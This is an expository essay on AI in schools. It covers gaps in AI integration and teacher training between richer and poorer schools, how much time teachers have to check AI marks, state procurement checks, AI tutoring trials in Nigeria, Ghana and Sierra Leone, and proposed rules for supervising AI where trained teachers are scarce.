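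For lunches, one standard deviation is about 26 percentage points. Take an average school where half the pupils qualify, and compare it with a school where three-quarters do. If scores follow a bell curve, the second school would typically be at about the 46th percentile rather than the 50th. Disadvantage on its own explains roughly 1% of the variation in schools' scores:

0.11² ≈ 0.012

This gap is small, and pupil poverty alone is a very weak predictor of how well a school has integrated AI. The gap may still matter, because it adds to poorer pupils' often limited access to devices and home internet, and because an average of seven parts can hide a larger gap in one of them.

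District size accounts for about a third of the gap, which shrank from about 0.11 to 0.07 when Campos and Singleton compared schools in districts of similar size. A large district can employ someone to write an AI policy and test tools for a hundred schools, while in a small district that job may fall to a superintendent with many other duties. Spending per pupil explained very little more. However, the link between district size and integration was imprecise, and large districts may differ from small ones in other ways that matter more.

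The factors that raise a school's score mostly do not explain the gap between rich and poor schools. Schools whose principals believed that AI had already improved learning scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher, by far the strongest link in the survey, but accounting for these beliefs did not narrow the gap. Accounting for the obstacles that principals named, such as cost or teachers' lack of skills, did not narrow it either. A campaign to make principals more enthusiastic might therefore raise scores everywhere without narrowing the gap. It could also make oversight worse if enthusiastic principals are less inclined to look for errors.

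### Private and charter schools

Private schools score 0.39 to 0.44 standard deviations below ordinary public schools, which suggests that money does not decide which schools can govern AI. This gap is larger than the predicted difference of about 0.36 between a public school where no pupil qualifies for free or reduced-price lunches and one where every pupil does. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, score 0.23 to 0.33 below other public schools.

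One explanation is that these schools have no district office to do the work for them. This would fit the finding on district size, but Campos and Singleton could not test it directly because their measures of district size don't apply in the same way to private and charter schools. Another explanation is that some private schools want less AI. These schools would be rated as weaker on an index that gives higher scores for using AI and planning to use more of it.

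Private schools may also put fewer of their rules in writing. In a separate part of the analysis, the researchers looked for each school's published rules on mobile phones and found them for 96% of ordinary public schools and 57% of private ones. A private school with classes of twelve and no written AI policy could easily supervise AI better than a public school with classes of thirty-five and a good policy. In small, poor districts, a missing policy is more likely to mean that nobody had time to write one.

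### What principals may not know

Only 1.7% of the invited principals answered. Campos and Singleton weighted the answers so that the schools resembled the national mix. They also offered randomly chosen principals a guaranteed payment of $10 or $20 to see whether more reluctant respondents would change the results. The payments raised the response rate from 1.3% to 1.9%, and the gaps stayed about the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares willing principals with slightly less willing ones, and the 98% who didn't answer could still be different.

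Principals also may not know what happens in classrooms. A teacher can paste essays into a chatbot at home without telling anyone, and a principal who paid for a training day may not remember who missed it. Teachers themselves report gaps in training and guidance. In an early 2026 survey by the EdWeek Research Center, 42% of teachers said they had received no training on using generative AI in the classroom, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training, according to *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026). In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 2,069 public school teachers about guidance on ten tasks for which they might use AI. About a third (34%) had no guidance, 48% had only informal guidance, which includes in-person conversations, and 18% had formal guidance, according to Semafor's *Teachers aren’t getting formal guidance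 on AI, poll finds* (2026).

A teacher whose only guidance is a conversation in the corridor, even a good one, has no record to show when a parent asks why she did or didn't overrule the software. A written policy may not help her much either. Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear, according to an article about Stanford University's AI Index (Constantin, 2026).

### Training in low-poverty and high-poverty districts

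The gap in training looks much wider than the gap in the index. RAND surveyed about 300 districts in autumn 2024 and found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. Across all districts, the share had risen from 23% to 48% in a year. Based on districts' plans, RAND projected that nearly all low-poverty districts, but only about six in ten high-poverty ones, would have trained teachers by autumn 2025 (Banerji, 2025, *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI*).

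It is not clear whether that happened. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of 87% for high-income districts and 62% for low-income ones, which would mean that the gap had narrowed only from 28 points to 25. But it cites RAND's 2025 report, so these may be the projections and not a new count.

RAND's figures are hard to compare with Campos and Singleton's index. RAND compared two groups of districts on training alone, while the index averages seven items across the whole range of schools and covers a later date. RAND also counted a district as soon as it had trained some teachers. As more districts do so, the gap will shrink, even if the amount of training still differs widely between them. Dusseault and colleagues report that only 2% of teachers say they have had substantial training.

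Of the 14 district leaders whom RAND interviewed, some offered full days of training and others sent "bite-sized" content by email. Eleven put the training together themselves, partly from technology companies' material, and half of the 14 struggled to find experts who knew how to use AI in education. Most of the effort went into making teachers less anxious. Leaders explained how AI works and what its limits are, let teachers play with a chatbot, and showed them how to plan lessons with ChatGPT or MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers.

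This was a reasonable way to start in 2024, but two years later many schools have not moved far beyond it. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, an organisation that trains teachers, told Heubeck that schools "can't stop with efficiencies". Garner wants teachers to learn how AI can help them adapt lessons and follow pupils' thinking. Such training would be more ambitious than lesson planning, but it would still teach how to use AI, and a teacher could master it without practising how to spot a wrong mark.

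### Whether training makes teachers better at checking

Neither these surveys nor the experiment by Goulas and colleagues with Greek teachers tested whether trained teachers catch more of an AI's errors. Green's finding that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it did not come from teachers, and a course designed to reduce automation bias is very different from an afternoon spent trying out a chatbot.

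Comfort with AI may not help teachers supervise it. In the Greek experiment, teachers who felt confident with technology seemed to defer more to a harsh AI mark, so training that mainly builds confidence could increase this deference. All but one of RAND's 14 leaders made the training voluntary, which probably attracted the keenest teachers first. In the EdWeek survey, 13% of teachers were not at all eager to learn more about integrating AI into their teaching, and another 24% were only slightly eager. Some of these sceptics might make good reviewers, but they are the least likely to attend training on what to look for.

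Training on the limits of AI should help more, especially if it covers the tool the teacher uses. An English department could learn in an hour that its marking tool bunches marks in the middle and scores plain writing too low, and then look at twenty examples. The teachers would then know which essays to reread. But somebody first has to find out how the tool goes wrong, and few schools can do this alone.

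### Qualifications, class size and time

Outside the United States, the most useful comparison of teachers comes from the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey. In 2024, about a third of lower secondary teachers in OECD countries had used AI in their work in the previous year. The share was under 20% in France and Japan and about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Around three-quarters of the teachers who had not used AI said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. They may still have to oversee it, because their pupils use it and their school may buy a tool for them. The survey covers mostly rich and middle-income countries and relies on what teachers say about their own skills.

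Many poorer countries are short of teachers with basic qualifications. About a fifth of the world's teachers did not meet their country's minimum standard in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division. The share was 30 to 40% in sub-Saharan Africa and close to zero in Europe and Northern America. Worldwide, the proportion of primary teachers with the minimum qualification rose only from 80% to 82% between 2015 and 2024, and at secondary level it fell slightly.

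Each country sets its own minimum qualification for teachers, so a teacher who is qualified in one might not be in another. A certificate is only a rough sign of what a teacher knows. Some unqualified teachers know their subject very well, and a qualified history teacher may have to cover physics. Oversight depends on whether the teacher could have marked the work correctly herself, which varies by subject.

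Knowledge is only one of the things she needs, along with power, time and motivation, and shortages multiply. Suppose that two teachers each review AI marks for four classes, that judging an essay properly takes six minutes, and that each teacher picks essays at random until her time runs out:

| | Specialist with small classes | Non-specialist with large classes |
|---|---|---|
| Essays a week | 4 × 25 = 100 | 4 × 50 = 200 |
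| Time for checking | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Essays she can judge | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong marks she recognises in those essays | 80% | 40% |
| Share of all wrong marks that she catches | 40% | 4% |

The figures are invented, but no single difference in the table is extreme. The second teacher has twice as many pupils, less than half the time and half the chance of recognising an error, so she catches a tenth of the share of wrong marks that the first teacher does. A training course could improve only her chance of recognising an error. If it doubled that chance to 80%, she would still catch 8% of the wrong marks.

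American teachers are short of time too. The Educator's *America's AI edge stops at the classroom door, study finds* (2026) reports on an American College of Education survey of 694 teachers. They worked an average of 7.7 hours a week beyond their contracts, and 54% had received no AI training. The college's interim head, Jodi Feikema, argues that AI training should replace something else on teachers' timetables. Checking AI marks should also replace other work, because a school that adds it to a full week is relying on unpaid overtime.

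AI might free some of that time. Teachers who used AI tools every week reported saving about six hours a week in 2025, according to *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*, an article from the National Association of State Boards of Education. If the saving is real, two of those hours would be enough to reread twenty essays. But these are teachers' own estimates, and they include time saved on grading, some of which may have come from not reading the work.

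### Sharing the work between districts

If small districts struggle because each has to do everything itself, they could share the work. Suppose an AI specialist costs $120,000 a year. A district with 12,000 pupils would pay $10 per pupil, while a district with 600 would pay $200. Twenty districts of 600 pupils could share the specialist for $10 per pupil, although the specialist would then have to work with twenty superintendents.

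Washington State gave its nine educational service districts, regional bodies that support local districts, money to add staff for educational technology and AI. According to the National Association of State Boards of Education (NASBE), they help with training, troubleshooting, cybersecurity and outside partnerships. A regional team could also test a marking tool on a few hundred essays by local pupils, collect teachers' corrections from many schools and tell all of them what the tool gets wrong. Teachers would still have to check the marking of each pupil's essay themselves, but they would spend less time on preparation.

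NASBE gives no results for Washington's scheme, and the link between district size and integration is only weak evidence that the scheme will work. A specialist who visits a school once a term may have less influence than someone in the school's own district office. Private schools might gain as much as small districts if they could join the scheme.

Ohio requires every district to have an AI policy but lets districts adopt the state's model instead of writing their own. This spares a small district the drafting, but it could adopt the model quickly and change nothing in its classrooms. Most states do less. The Center on Reinventing Public Education's *Leading Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes most state action as ad hoc and fragmented. Dusseault and colleagues, also at the centre, add that state agencies are reluctant to impose requirements, and that the districts most in need of help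 are often the least able to act on voluntary advice.

### Checking tools before schools buy them

Schools have little reliable information about the AI products they buy. *Study*, a September 2026 EdSurge article by Apfel, describes a review by the non-profit EdReports of ten companies that had added AI features to teaching materials. Only one offered third-party evidence that the features improved learning. The sample is limited, but a small district has little power to demand better evidence from any of these companies.

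A state can check AI tools on behalf of all its schools. Utah vets them for privacy and negotiates lower prices on some of them for its districts. But a tool that protects pupils' data can still mark their essays badly. To support oversight, a state's checks would also have to cover how often the tool is wrong, for which pupils, and whether a teacher can easily see and change its output.

Louisiana went further and paid for pilots of AI reading and mathematics tools on condition that they included independent research. Dusseault and colleagues say that early results were positive and that the state expanded the promising tools, but they give no figures. Of the state schemes they describe, this one is the most likely to show when a tool doesn't work.

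Under common procurement, a tool that passes a state's tests may still do worse in a particular school, as the very different results at three British universities suggest. If the state misses a fault, every district that trusted its approval gets the faulty tool. Suppliers also update their AI without telling anyone, which makes an approval out of date. A state could require suppliers by contract to announce any change of model and let the state repeat its tests. No small district has the bargaining power to insist on this alone.

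### Training programmes and what they count

The largest programmes report how many teachers they reach. Utah has trained more than 6,500 educators in planning lessons with AI, and a pilot in Indiana reached 2,500 teachers in 116 schools. According to *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (Vilcarino, 2026), the National Academy for AI Instruction aims to train 400,000 teachers. The academy, a partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (a union) and major AI developers, held its first session in March 2026. The developers know their products well and can pay for training that poor districts cannot afford. But they also benefit when teachers use AI more, and have less reason to teach them when to reject it.

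New teachers may arrive better prepared, since most teacher education programmes in the United States now include at least some instruction on AI (Klein, 2026, *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education*). Teachers already in schools may have a chance to catch up. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use of AI has held steady over the past year, while the share of teachers without training fell from 50% in autumn 2025 to 42% a few months later.

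The organisers of any of these programmes could cheaply test whether it improves oversight. They could give teachers thirty essays with AI marks, five of them deliberately wrong, and choose at random who does the exercise before the course and who does it afterwards. If those who had taken the course corrected more of the five wrong marks, the training worked. The organisers would also have to count changes to the other twenty-five marks, because a course that only made teachers more suspicious would lead them to change more marks of both kinds.

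## Using AI where trained teachers are scarce

Some schools won't have anyone trained to supervise AI for years, however good the training programmes become. Aminata, another invented pupil, is fourteen, like Ruth, but lives in a rural district of a poor country. Her mathematics class has sixty pupils and a teacher who never studied the subject beyond school. A charity offers the school thirty tablets with an AI tutor. The teacher could hand them out and keep order, but he often wouldn't be able to tell whether the tutor was right.

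The argument for accepting the tablets goes like this:

1. Pupils like Aminata learn very little at present.
2. AI tutoring can help them to learn more.
3. Waiting until the school has staff who can supervise the AI properly would cost pupils years.
4. Weakly supervised AI is therefore better for them than none, and the school should put up with the weaker oversight.

Opponents reply that errors go unnoticed where nobody can check for them, that pupils there have fewer ways to complain, and that cheap AI gives governments an excuse not to hire teachers.

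### How little pupils learn and how long they would wait

Few people dispute that pupils in schools that lack trained teachers learn little. About 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text, according to World Bank figures that De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) cite in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. In Africa, fewer than 15% of pupils reach minimum proficiency in mathematics by the end of middle school, as Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*. These figures show how much pupils need help, but they aren't evidence that AI provides it, since one could cite the same need to defend almost any product.

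The wait for qualified teachers could be long. If the share of primary teachers with their country's minimum qualification keeps rising as slowly as it has since 2015, it will take about 80 years to reach 100%. Demand is growing too. De Simone and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2040 countries in sub-Saharan Africa will need 21% more secondary teachers per year.

But running an AI lesson takes much less training than qualifying as a teacher. Teachers in the trials below trained for one to three days. Aminata's school may therefore have a third option, which is to give its teachers a few days' training and use the tutor.

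### Trials in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone

Three trials have tested AI tutors with pupils in West African schools. Google ran the most recent with the education organisation Fab AI and reported it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Gains are reported in standard deviations, and the gain in the Sierra Leone trial was enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

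| | Benin City, Nigeria | Ghana | Port Loko, Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4 | Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp | Gemini's Guided Learning |
| Pupils | 759 took the final test, mostly aged about 15 | 477 took both tests, grades 3 to 8 | 1,423 took both tests, aged 13 and over |
| Schools | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Use | Two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks in 2024 | Two 30-minute sessions a week, with tests about seven months apart in 2023 | Two lessons a week for eight weeks in 2025 |
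| Comparison group | No after-school sessions | No Rori during study hall | Ordinary mathematics lessons |
| Gain | 0.24 in English | 0.36 in mathematics | 0.26 in mathematics |

All three gains are large for education trials. De Simone and colleagues cite a review that found a median effect of 0.10 in trials in poorer countries. The pupils took the tests without AI, so the gains reflect more than AI's help with their work. However, each trial has weaknesses.

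In Nigeria, pupils who won a place got up to 18 hours of extra English after school, while the others got none. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time alone explains the gain, because human tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, but the trial can't separate the effect of the time from that of the AI. Only 64% of the pupils with a place and 50% of those without one took the final test. The gain held up in statistical checks for this dropout but was less robust to the choice of schools. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when the largest school was left out. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which rules out calculation errors but not problems with the design.

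The schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's material, gave a more reassuring result. Pupils who had won a place scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. De Simone and colleagues project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions, depending on attendance. The projection assumes that every extra session would add as much as the first twelve did, which is hard to believe.

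The Ghana result is less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools, five to Rori and six to the comparison group, but calculated statistical significance as if they had assigned 477 pupils individually. An unusually good year at two of the Rori schools could explain much of the difference. About 30% of the pupils in the Rori schools missed the second test, compared with 20% in the others. All the schools belonged to Rising Academies, the network that created Rori.

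The Sierra Leone trial had the fairest comparison, since pupils used Gemini in lessons they would have had anyway. An outside organisation set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But the 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The Gemini lessons also involved more preparation, work in pairs and a class discussion, which may explain some of the gain.

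None of the three trials followed pupils for months after the programme ended, so nobody knows how much of the gain lasted.

### What the adults did

In Nigeria, teachers received three days of training and attended every AI session. They warned pupils that the AI could be wrong, gave them a prompt to start with and walked around to keep them on task. They had a handbook, a group chat for problems and suggested follow-up questions. Monitors recorded what happened in each session. The power and the internet often failed, but pupils could use the AI for most of the sessions.

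Teachers in Sierra Leone received only a day of training, but did more in the lessons. They set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, led a discussion after the pupils' conversations with Gemini and summed up. Throughout the trial, each school also had a monitor who charged the tablets and dealt with technical faults. Few poor schools could afford to employ a monitor permanently.

Rori, the tutor used in Ghana, comes closest to the one that Aminata's school would have. Pupils worked on their own, and teachers were in the room mainly to fix technical problems. But people had built many of the teaching decisions into Rori beforehand. It took pupils through more than 500 short lessons in a set curriculum, each with an explanation and practice questions, and gave a hint before a worked solution.

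The first two trials support using AI with trained teachers, so they can't show that pupils would gain without them. Evidence on less structured use is discouraging. In Türkiye, the plain chatbot lowered exam scores even with two adults in the room. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* describes a study from China in which pupils' homework improved but their exam results fell sharply after they began using generative AI on their own. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), an experiment in higher education, concludes that gains came less from adopting an AI assistant than from guiding how students used it.

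The guidance could come from a teacher, as in Nigeria, or be built into the software, as in Ghana. If software can supply most of it, Aminata's teacher may not need to know much mathematics. So far, the evidence for this comes from one small trial in a single network of schools. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes a pilot in 24 Ghanaian schools, including government ones, in *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings*. The pilot is designed to test whether the gains depend on how well schools run the sessions. A larger trial is to follow in 45 schools with about 8,100 pupils, according to J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*. Those results will matter more for schools like Aminata's than another success with well-supported teachers.

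### Pupils who gain least

In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who were already doing well gained more from AI. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil's first test score exceeded the average. If the same line holds below the average, a pupil one standard deviation behind gained only:

0.258 − 0.195 ≈ 0.06

In Nigeria, pupils at every level benefited, but those from better-off homes benefited more. Some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before.

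This is a problem for the argument for use, because its first two premises are in tension. The worse pupils read, the more help they need and the less they can get from a tutor that communicates in writing. Teachers in Sierra Leone mentioned gaps in both reading and digital skills, and Google acknowledges that helping pupils who start behind will take deliberate work on the lessons as well as better AI. If Aminata reads fluently, she might do well while a classmate who reads poorly learns almost nothing.

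### Giving the AI to teachers

A school could also give AI only to its teachers. In Sierra Leone, a chatbot called TheTeacher.AI answers teachers' questions through WhatsApp. In *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?*, Choi, Garrod and colleagues (2023) say they chose teachers as the users partly because few pupils had devices and partly because of safeguarding concerns. They also worried about false answers, which pupils would find hard to check, and judged it safest for now to use LLMs where people can oversee them.

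The chatbot proved cheap and fairly popular. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, analysed 40,350 questions from 469 teachers over 17 months. Teachers sent an average of 8.4 a month, and a thousand answers cost about $0.30 at 2024 prices, including mobile data. A year of answers for one teacher therefore costs about three cents:

8.4 × 12 × 0.30 / 1,000 ≈ $0.03

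Getting teachers started was harder. Choi and colleagues introduced the chatbot to 1,000 primary teachers at a government workshop. Only about half of the teachers had WhatsApp numbers, and 131 had used the chatbot within three months. Some needed help to add a contact to their phone, and many asked broad questions, such as how to teach maths. Weak subject knowledge made it harder for them to ask more precise questions.

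A shortage of trained teachers also makes the AI's answers harder to check, because a teacher can catch a mistake only if she knows enough to doubt the answer. Björkegren and colleagues asked 25 teachers from around the world to judge answers without knowing where they came from. The teachers thought that 10% of the AI's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the web pages that a search had returned for the same questions. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, and current models make fewer mistakes. Still, one in three primary teachers in Sierra Leone had no teaching qualification, and a teacher who copies a wrong answer onto the blackboard passes it on to a class of 42 pupils on average.

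Neither study measured what pupils learned. So far the evidence shows only that some teachers find the chatbot useful, though it may well improve lessons.

### A good teacher, the present one, or the same money

How good AI has to be depends on what it replaces. A good mathematics teacher would probably be better for Aminata than an AI tutor on a tablet, because the teacher would notice if Aminata had stopped trying or hadn't eaten. But the charity isn't offering a teacher, so the school should compare the tutor with the lessons it has now. If the current teacher explains one topic in ten wrongly and the tutor one in fifty, pupils would learn fewer mistakes from the tutor even if nobody checked it.

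A ministry or charity has more choices because it can spend the money on something else. Vota (2026), in *Ambitious AI in Education Can Beat $11 Per Child Phone Tutoring*, points to a programme in which human tutors call children on basic phones. In trials in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda, calls and text messages raised numeracy by 0.32 standard deviations for about $11 per child. In Nepal and the Philippines, government teachers made the calls, and their pupils gained at least as much as those whose tutors worked for charities.

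| | Gain | Cost per pupil | Gain per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, the pilot as it ran | 0.24 | $48 | 0.5 |
| Nigeria, each additional pupil | 0.24 | $9 | 2.7 |
| Phone tutoring by people | 0.32 | $11 | 2.9 |
| Rori in Ghana, each additional pupil | 0.36 | $5 | 7.2 |

The last column is just one figure divided by the other, and the programmes used different tests with children of different ages. Rori looks best, but its $5 cost excludes set-up, and its gain was measured in 11 schools, all in one network. Phone tutoring has evidence from five countries. Children also don't have to read long messages, and they speak to an adult who can hear when something is wrong.

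AI therefore has no clear cost advantage over tutors who teach by phone, but it takes up less of adults' time. A tutor can call only one child at a time, while one adult can sit with thirty pupils using Rori. In a district that has some money but almost no spare adults, AI could be the better choice even if it costs more per unit of learning.

### Unseen errors, complaints and vacant posts

The trials partly address the worry about unseen errors. Pupils' test scores rose on average, even after any harm from wrong explanations they believed. A tutor that often misled pupils would be unlikely to produce such results. But the average could still rise if the tutor taught one topic badly or confused one group of pupils. If an update made the tutor worse, schools without a specialist would be the last to notice.

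The pupils in Sierra Leone had 7,421 conversations with Gemini. Google had another of its models classify them, and reports that 97.4% of messages were on topic and that only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. These results are encouraging about how pupils used the tutor, but they don't show how often Gemini's mathematics was wrong, because the classification covered only topics, pupils' aims and teaching methods.

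Pupils there probably have fewer ways to complain, though this is harder to measure. A parent who never learned algebra can't recognise when the tutor teaches it wrongly, and may have nobody to complain to. Shared devices also make complaints harder to investigate. In Sierra Leone, pupils worked in pairs and different pairs used the same tablet, so Google could not link conversations to individual pupils' results. If Aminata complained in that situation, even a helpful official might not be able to find her conversation.

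The fear that AI will replace teachers is about budgets. Choi and colleagues note that teachers account for about three-quarters of primary education spending in developing countries, so a finance minister seeking savings will look at teaching posts. The trials don't support replacing teachers, since all of them had teachers in the room. J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports consistent gains where schools used older software to complement teaching and mixed results where it replaced teaching. That software followed prewritten rules, so current AI might do better as a replacement, but a ministry that left posts empty on this basis would be risking its pupils' education.

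None of this shows that AI has already reduced hiring. A ministry could lower the risk of that happening by still counting a post as vacant when an AI tutor covers the lessons. That would make a temporary measure less likely to become permanent.

### One strict standard or a lower one for poor schools

Suppose a ministry requires every AI lesson to have a trained teacher who can check the AI tutor's answers. Ruth's school meets this requirement, but Aminata's doesn't. Aminata may then use a free chatbot on a relative's phone, with no teaching plan, no log and nobody watching, the kind of use with the worst evidence. A strict rule protects her from bad AI tutors at school, but it may also exclude good ones.

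Suppose instead that the ministry exempts schools that are short of staff. Aminata gets the tutor, but the pupils least able to complain have the least protection. Suppliers could sell their unfinished products to exempt schools, and an exemption that lasts as long as the shortage could last for decades.

The dilemma is less severe if suppliers do more of the work. A ministry can require every AI tutor to follow the national curriculum, give hints before answers, keep a log and respond safely when a child discloses abuse. These rules can be the same for Ruth and Aminata, because the supplier does the work once for all schools. The rules would raise the price somewhat, and schools would still need an adult in the room, because software can't detect that a pupil has been crying.

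The ministry can also vary its rules by use instead of by school. The EU's AI Act already does this when it treats a tool for practice more lightly than one for grades. Every pupil then has the same protection for the same use, and a school with few trained staff can use AI for fewer things. Such a scheme might look like this:

| Use of AI | What every school must have |
|---|---|
| Teachers' own preparation | Brief training, and a colleague or adviser to ask about doubtful answers |
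| Practice with a structured tutor, no grades | An adult in the room with a few days' training, regular tests on paper, and outside checks of the logs |
| Open-ended chatbot for pupils | A trained teacher who plans and leads the lesson |
| Marks that count | A qualified person who judges the work and decides the mark |
| Accusations of cheating | A qualified person who investigates and could support the case without the AI |

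The rule is stricter for marks than for feedback on practice work because, without AI, a person will still have to grade each pupil. In a class of sixty, however, a pupil may get no comments on her practice work unless an AI provides them, so even imperfect feedback can be a gain.

This scheme has a drawback, because schools with the largest classes would benefit most from AI marking, and an unqualified teacher's marks may be worse than an AI's. A regional panel of qualified markers could help with the most important exams. For ordinary term grades, the ministry would have to accept that some pupils get a less accurate mark from a teacher than an AI might have given, though the teacher can at least discuss the mark with the pupil.

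### Supervision from a distance

A district could employ the expert that Aminata's school lacks. The expert could answer teachers' questions, receive urgent alerts and read a sample of conversations, though she couldn't approve every message.

The Sierra Leone figures suggest that reading a sample is affordable. If each of the 7,421 conversations takes five minutes to read, a 5% sample takes:

371 × 5 / 60 ≈ 31 hours

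So one person could check two months of use in 24 classrooms in about a week. If the tutor made a particular mistake in one conversation out of fifty, the chance that the sample would miss it entirely is:

0.98³⁷¹ ≈ 0.06%

This assumes that the reader recognises the mistake when she sees it, so she should be a mathematics specialist. Software could search the rest for similar cases, preferably using a model made by a different company from the tutor's, although different LLMs often make the same mistakes.

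An audit like this protects future pupils from common faults but would probably miss rare ones. The school would still need an adult whom a child in danger could reach the same day. None of the three trials tested whether a regional audit can replace expertise in the classroom, so a ministry that relied on one should start with a few districts.

Permission to use a tutor on these terms could last two years. To renew it, a district would have to show that its pupils had improved more on paper tests than pupils at similar schools still waiting for the tablets, that the weakest readers had also gained, and that it had not cut teaching posts. Under such a rule, Aminata's school could reasonably accept a structured tutor to supplement her teacher's lessons. If the charity is offering an open-ended chatbot and no training, the school should ask for something else.
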